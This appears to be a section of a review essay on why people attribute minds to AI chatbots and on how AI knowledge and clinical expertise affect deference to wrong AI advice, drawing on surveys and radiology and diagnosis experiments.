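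According to Chiarella and colleagues, Blake Lemoine thought LaMDA was sentient because it could apparently discuss emotions, morality and self-awareness. *Personality testing of large language models* adds that he compared its perception, and its ability to express thoughts and feelings such as worry, to those of a human child. His reasons were mostly based on what LaMDA wrote about itself. Similar statements made an AI seem more conscious to many of Kang's participants, so Lemoine's reasons at least resemble the cues that affect other people.

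Chiarella and colleagues use the case to illustrate what they call the "gate effect". They propose that once something shows fluent language or self-reflection, people quickly credit it with feelings, and that without these signs people discount other evidence. Fish, for example, learn to avoid harm and trade one goal off against another, but in surveys people are much less willing to call fish conscious than mammals. The gate effect would explain why a chatbot with no body can seem more sentient than a fish. It doesn't explain why fluent writing made an AI seem less conscious to one group of Kang's participants, or why Colombatto's participants rated ChatGPT high on intelligence but very low on emotion. Even if the effect exists, it doesn't seem to lead most people to credit AI with much feeling.

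Lemoine may be right that LaMDA's talk of worry persuaded him, but his account also leaves out his own leading questions, which may have encouraged LaMDA to describe itself as having feelings. *Deanthropomorphising NLP* argues that describing LaMDA as conscious is part of a wider problem of research and journalism describing AI in human terms. Such language may have contributed to Lemoine's belief, but reading a few pages of it had little effect on people's opinions in Hou's experiment, and talking to the model himself was a much stronger influence on Lemoine.

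In May 2026, the evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins suggested in an opinion piece that Anthropic's chatbot Claude may be conscious. According to ScienceAlert, he gave a different reason, arguing that Claude's sophisticated abilities are hard to explain without some kind of inner experience. He also wrote that when he suspects Claude isn't conscious, he doesn't tell "her" for fear of hurting her feelings.

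Dawkins's appeal to Claude's abilities is unexpected, because participants in Kadambi's experiment didn't find a more competent chatbot any more human. One explanation is that Dawkins was arguing about what could produce such abilities, whereas Kadambi's participants were giving quick impressions after short exchanges. Another is that Claude's manner had already won him over, and its abilities seemed to him a more respectable reason to give in print. His worry about Claude's feelings would fit that, since people don't worry about a calculator's feelings, however capable it is. But he may have been joking, or polite out of habit while remaining unsure, and we can't tell which from a published essay.

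Koplin and Moss think the decisive cue is the character that developers give a chatbot. In ScienceAlert, they argue that few people would think a "raw" language model was conscious, because it only continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it might answer, or it might treat the question as a line from a crime novel and continue the plot. They argue that the impression of a mind appears once developers have shaped the model into a helpful assistant that answers as itself, and they point out that a chatbot can play a squirrel just as well.

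Neither Dawkins's case nor Lemoine's can test this claim about what people would see, because both men talked to a system that already had a conversational character. We also don't know how many of Lemoine's colleagues had similar conversations with LaMDA and thought nothing of them, since an engineer who wasn't convinced wouldn't make the news. To test Koplin and Moss's idea, researchers could have two groups do the same task, such as finishing a short story, one with an assistant and the other with the raw model it came from. If people saw just as much of a mind in the raw model, the assistant's character could not be the main cue.

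## Comparisons of experts and novices

The three-factor theory predicts that people with more AI knowledge will see less of a mind in AI systems. Domain expertise, such as a radiologist's skill at reading scans, shouldn't have this effect, but it should make wrong advice easier to reject.

Researchers have mostly studied mind attribution and deference to AI in different people. The evidence on mind attribution comes largely from comparing people who know more and less about AI, while the evidence on deference comes largely from studies of doctors.

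### AI knowledge and perceived minds

Mara, Bauer and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison in *Beyond Disposition*. They showed laypeople and AI experts excerpts from realistic conversations with a language model, and tested whether personality or AI knowledge better predicted how much each person anthropomorphised it. Knowledge was the better predictor. In both groups, people who knew more about AI anthropomorphised the model less, according to *Paper accepted at the CHI Conference on Human Factors in Computing Systems* (2026), a summary by Human-IST, a research institute at the University of Fribourg.

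Experts differ from laypeople in many ways besides knowledge, such as education and the opinions of their colleagues. Those differences are unlikely to explain the whole result, because knowledge also made a difference among the experts themselves. The result is still a correlation. People who already think of computers as mere machines may be more drawn to studying how they work, and people who know the accepted view in their field may give it on a questionnaire whatever their first impression was. Chen's short video taught randomly chosen people a little about next-word prediction but did not lower their ratings of mind.

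Laypeople who anthropomorphised the model more also had stronger intentions to use it, while experts who anthropomorphised it more felt more uncomfortable. Perhaps experts regard humanlike replies as a trick, or feel uneasy when they notice themselves responding to a program as they would to a person. The two findings are not direct opposites, because people can feel uncomfortable with a tool and still use it every day.

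In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) compared 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences with 825 American adults. In May 2024, they asked both groups about "subjective experience", defined as the ability to experience the world from a single point of view, including perceiving and feeling. The median researcher gave a 1% chance that AI systems already had it, and the median member of the public gave 5%. The averages were higher, at 12% and 16%, because a minority in each group gave high figures. The public's median is close to the 6 out of 100 that Colombatto's American participants gave ChatGPT that summer.

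The researchers' lower estimates for current systems fit the theory, but the gap is small, and it reverses for future systems. Researchers gave a median chance of 70% that AI would have subjective experience by 2100, against the public's 60%. They also gave a lower median chance that it would never happen (10%, against 25%). So people who know a lot about AI are a little more doubtful about the machines they know, but they don't generally reject the idea that a machine could feel.

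The two groups disagreed more about what a machine's abilities imply. Most of the public thought an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or judge, or to write complex books. There was no ability on the list that a majority of the researchers thought required it. Many laypeople would therefore take good counselling from a chatbot as evidence of feeling, but most researchers would not. If these views have stayed the same, the gap between the groups may have grown since 2024 as chatbots have improved.

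### Humanlike wording in research papers

AI researchers often write that a model "knows" or "thinks" something. Ibrahim and Cheng (2026), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, measured how common this is with a score called AnthroScore. A program hides the word for the system in a sentence, such as "model", and a language model estimates how likely various pronouns are to fill the gap. The score is

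A = log [ P("he" or "she") / P("it") ]

A score of 0 means that human and non-human pronouns are equally likely, and a score of 1 means that a human pronoun is about 2.7 times as likely as a non-human one. Ibrahim and Cheng counted an abstract as anthropomorphic if at least one sentence about a system scored above 0.

The share of computational linguistics abstracts with humanlike wording rose from 5% in 2007 to 11% in 2022. Among computer science preprints that mention large language models, the share rose from just over 40% in January 2023 to 48% in December 2024. The exact level in the preprints is doubtful because the paper's graph of the same trend only goes up to 30%, but both the text and the graph show that humanlike wording became more common.

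The score does not show what the writers believe. Lecture slides from Stanford give the example of a sentence saying that language models "don't actually think" and tend to make things up. It still scores 1.9, which means that a human pronoun is nearly seven times as likely as "it". *AnthroSet* (Lonke, Bloem and Sommerauer, 2025) tested this kind of measure on 600 hand-labelled utterances and found that it has limitations, partly because the field's terminology is becoming more humanlike. A researcher who writes that a model "hallucinates" may simply be using the standard term for a confident false statement.

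Convenience probably explains much of the wording. Ibrahim and Cheng accept that human terms give researchers "intuitive scaffolding" for complicated ideas, and Heidelberg University's interview *In Conversation* defends figurative language as a way to avoid getting lost in technical details. "The model thinks the answer is 12" is much shorter than an account of the probabilities behind each word.

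Ibrahim and Cheng worry more about the assumptions that come with the words. For example, researchers often have a model write out its reasoning step by step in ordinary language, as a person might. Ibrahim and Cheng point to work in which a model reasons with its internal numbers instead, and argue that researchers have neglected such methods because they think of models as humanlike. That may be so, but researchers could also choose written steps because they work well or because people can read them, so the choice of method doesn't reveal a belief in machine minds either.

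Dreksler's survey gives a better idea of what researchers believe. In 2024, the typical AI researcher thought it almost certain that no AI system had experiences, even though the word counts found humanlike wording in more than 40% of that year's abstracts about language models. The survey and the word counts sampled different people, and a researcher could believe that a model has beliefs and goals but no feelings. Still, many of the people who wrote the abstracts probably did not mean to imply that the models had feelings.

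### Why people who know less about AI may be keener to use it

Across seven studies in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel mostly found that people who knew less about AI were more willing to use it. However, all 36 executives they asked at an insurance company said they would target AI products at customers who knew more about AI.

Some studies measured people's knowledge with multiple-choice tests, which is better than asking them how much they think they know. In one study, 234 undergraduates rated how much of their written assignments they would let a chatbot do, from 1 (not using it) to 5 (submitting its text unchanged). Ratings were on average 0.05 points lower for each additional correct answer on a 25-question test, or half a point lower for ten more correct answers.

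In another study, 401 adults reported how often they had used various AI tools over the previous six months. Those who knew less about AI had used the tools more, so frequency of use is a poor measure of AI knowledge. In Colombatto and Fleming's survey, frequent ChatGPT users attributed more consciousness to it, perhaps partly because some of them knew little about it.

Tully and colleagues think the explanation is a sense of magic. Someone who knows little about AI may suppose that predicting whether a joke is funny takes a sense of humour, so a machine that can do it seems magical, and the awe this inspires makes the person want to use it. People who know how software finds patterns in text feel less awe. The public's views on therapists and judges in Dreksler's survey support the first step of this explanation, since many laypeople think that humanlike work requires humanlike experience.

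The later steps are less certain. Among 1,006 Americans, those who knew less about AI found it more magical, and this statistically explained part of their greater preference for AI over a human. But the analysis has the same weakness as Reani's mediation analysis, because nobody randomly assigned people to find AI magical. People can also find something magical, such as a card trick, without attributing a mind to it.

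In the last study, Tully and colleagues varied the kind of task. People who knew less about AI were keener on using it for tasks that seem to need distinctly human qualities, while people who knew more were keener on using it for tasks that don't. That pattern fits the magic account, but it could also come from careless answers. Someone who clicks at random will do badly on the knowledge test and, on average, give ratings near the middle of the scale. If most attentive people want a human to write a poem and a computer to do a calculation, careless people will seem unusually keen on AI poetry and doubtful about AI arithmetic. Carelessness is unlikely to explain everything, because the result with the undergraduates remained significant when the researchers excluded those who failed an attention check.

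### Wrong advice and clinical experience

Being willing to use AI is different from following it when it is wrong. Researchers have given doctors wrong advice to see whether they follow it, and three radiology studies compared groups with different amounts of experience.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. They also saw a suggested rating for each one, which they believed came from a new AI product. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion*, the first ten suggestions were all correct so that the system would seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

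In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) used a commercial program that marks possible aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on brain scans. Nine radiologists read the same 20 scans with and without the program, at least four weeks apart. Half the scans contained a false alarm.

In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 trainee radiologists written descriptions of 15 fictional breast cases. Each came with an AI estimate of cancer risk that either agreed with expert opinion or was badly wrong. The trainees then chose the next step, such as a biopsy or a routine check a year later.

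| Outcome | Least experienced | Moderately experienced | Most experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms rated correctly, AI right → AI wrong | 79.7% → 19.8% | 81.3% → 24.8% | 82.3% → 45.5% |
| False alarms on brain scans rated "certainly not" an aneurysm, no AI → AI | 63.3% → 23.3% | 60.0% → 46.7% | 63.3% → 63.3% |
| Correct next step for breast cases, AI right → AI wrong | 77.3% → 45.3% | no such group | 90.7% → 89.3% |

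The most experienced group resisted wrong advice best in all three studies, but how well they resisted it varied greatly. Very experienced radiologists still rated more than half the mammograms wrongly after a wrong suggestion, while senior trainees in the study of written cases were almost unaffected.

One likely reason is how easy the error was to see. The wrong risk estimates in the written cases were off by 33 to 80 percentage points, and the text described the findings, so a trainee who knew the rules could spot the conflict. Choosing between neighbouring categories for a blurry image is harder. The aneurysm program marked a spot that the radiologist could inspect. But that study had only three readers in each group, so one unusually stubborn radiologist could have changed the result a lot.

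The aneurysm study also has the best comparison, because the same people read the same scans without AI. The other two studies compare accuracy after right and wrong advice, so the drop combines the benefit of right advice with the harm of wrong advice.

Inexperienced readers gained more from the aneurysm program as well. They found 69% of the real aneurysms on their own and all of them with its help. But they were also easily swayed when the program was wrong, and recommended a follow-up MRI scan for 21 of the false alarms, compared with nine without AI.

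Experts may resist wrong advice because they can recognise it or because they distrust AI in general. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 9.6% among radiography students and by 4.3% among qualified radiographers. General distrust could explain that difference, since the qualified radiographers also trusted AI less. It fits the results of Dusunceli Atman and colleagues less well, because their senior trainees could evidently tell good estimates from bad ones. The senior trainees' median confidence in the AI estimate was 5 out of 5 when it was right and 1 when it was wrong, compared with 4 and 3 for the junior trainees.

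Even an expert can't correct an error without looking for it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study that tracked radiologists' eye movements. When the AI missed a cancer, the typical reader's detection rate fell from 71% to 39%, and the radiologists looked at the cancers less often and for less time. They may have known what a tumour looks like but never examined the place where it was.

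Wrong advice can also do harm without changing anyone's answer. *What's the Difference* (2026) cites a study in which an AI repeated a pathologist's mistaken estimate of how much of a sample was tumour, which reinforced the mistake. An experiment that counts only how often doctors switch to a wrong answer would miss this.

### Doctors trained to use AI

Most of these studies compare doctors by medical experience, so they provide little evidence on whether AI knowledge protects them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial, comes closer to testing this.

 

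For that trial, the researchers recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate a language model's output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half the physicians received unaltered recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Blinded reviewers scored the physicians' reasoning.

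The physicians with unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on average and put the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases. Those with the planted errors scored 73.3% and put it first in 76.1%. These averages understate the effect of a single bad recommendation, because half the second group's cases contained no error. If that group scored 84.9% on its error-free cases, it scored about 62% on the others. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that about 70% of the participants in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT, so the errors could not have misled everyone.

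The trial shows that wrong advice can still mislead doctors after 20 hours of training. The training may have helped, but every participant had taken it, so we can't tell whether untrained physicians would have done worse. No group worked without ChatGPT either, so we can't tell whether flawed recommendations were worse than none.

Information about a particular answer may help where general training falls short. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases using ChatGPT's recommendations, three of which contained planted errors. Some physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light showing how three other language models rated the recommendation's accuracy. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest. The traffic light may have helped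 mostly by pointing out the wrong answers, in which case the physicians were deferring to better advice rather than judging more independently.

Frequent use of AI tools seems to offer little protection against wrong suggestions, though the evidence is thin. A pilot study of mammography, *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, found that radiologists with little experience of AI tools and those with much had almost the same average error (0.05 and 0.06). Averages so close to zero probably mean that over-diagnoses and under-diagnoses cancelled out, but the spread of the errors was nearly identical too. However, the comparison covers all their errors, not only those that followed a wrong suggestion. Unlike Dratsch's study, this one also found no significant difference by experience of mammography.

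### Good advice that experts ignore

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured how often physicians followed a machine's wrong advice and how often they rejected its correct advice. They had 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries answer 16 questions each, first alone and then with the answer and sources from CORA, a system that uses a language model to search the medical literature. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

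Physicians adopted CORA's answer 64.3% of the time when they were wrong and CORA was right, and kept their own answer 64.6% of the time when they were right and CORA was wrong. They therefore made the wrong choice just over a third of the time in both situations. But the first situation arose far more often because CORA was usually right, so physicians failed to adopt a correct answer 61 times and gave up their own correct answer for CORA's wrong one 17 times.

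The physicians adopted CORA's correct advice 76.9% of the time when they thought its sources supported the answer, compared with 34.0% when they didn't. When CORA was wrong, they abandoned their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases if they thought a source supported CORA's answer, compared with two of 25 if they saw no support. The researchers did not randomly assign these impressions, and physicians may have judged the sources more favorably because CORA had already persuaded them.

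In practice, the harm from over-reliance also depends on how often the system is wrong. In the lung pathology trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI's prediction was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 readings. Pathologists corrected a mistaken diagnosis with its help in 477 readings and adopted a harmful error from it in 12. In the mammography experiment, by contrast, nearly a third of the suggestions after the first ten were wrong, and in the Pakistani trial half were. These two experiments measure how people respond to errors, but their error rates are much higher than a good system's would be.

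In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) report an experiment in which AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, even though the predictions contained useful information. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own opinions, although both may come from the same features of the image.

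The second mistake can make a radiologist too confident. Suppose a radiologist starts with even odds of pneumonia, and a shadow on the X-ray raises them to four to one. If the AI also reports odds of four to one, a radiologist who treats this as separate evidence will multiply the two and get 16 to one, or about 94%. But if the AI is responding to the same shadow, its report adds little, and the right figure is closer to 80%. So a radiologist can give too little weight to an AI that disagrees and still be overconfident when it agrees.

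Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) provide less direct evidence in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, for which they randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose cases with or without a language model. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Physicians may have ignored the model's good answers, or they may not have asked questions that produced them.

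These studies show that trained doctors discount good advice, but not that they do so more than novices would. Testing that would require giving both groups the same correct advice on cases they had first got wrong.

### Resisting advice and seeing a mind

Medical studies like these rarely measure mind attribution, so a doctor's resistance to wrong advice is not evidence that the doctor sees less of a mind in the software. A radiologist can dismiss a false alarm because the artery looks normal, without having any opinion about what the program is. A computer scientist who is certain that chatbots feel nothing may still accept a wrong answer about a rash, because knowing how language models work doesn't help much in diagnosing skin conditions.

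Learning more about AI might make people less inclined to think it has feelings but more inclined to accept its answers. In one of the studies by Tully and colleagues, people who knew more about AI thought it was more capable, and perceived competence is the best-supported explanation for why people defer to AI on factual questions. This is still a guess, because the study measured interest in using AI, not whether people followed its advice, and people who knew more were slightly less interested in using it.

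Experiments that vary humanlike cues seldom compare people by expertise. Cohn and colleagues compared generations, which differ in much more than their knowledge of AI. *What's the Difference* compares a humanlike voice with a machine-like one in AI-assisted self-diagnosis, which people usually do as patients. A warm voice might influence a patient who can't judge the diagnosis but not a doctor who can. Or it might make the system seem equally humanlike to both, as Reeves and Nass would expect, while only the patient takes its advice.

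Doctors also have reasons to defer to an AI that are unrelated to the machine itself. Two radiologists in the aneurysm study told Kim and colleagues that they would feel compelled to follow up on an AI finding even if they doubted it, because ignoring it could have legal consequences. Another said that referring doctors become uneasy when they hear of such a finding, and that radiologists then have to justify disagreeing with it.
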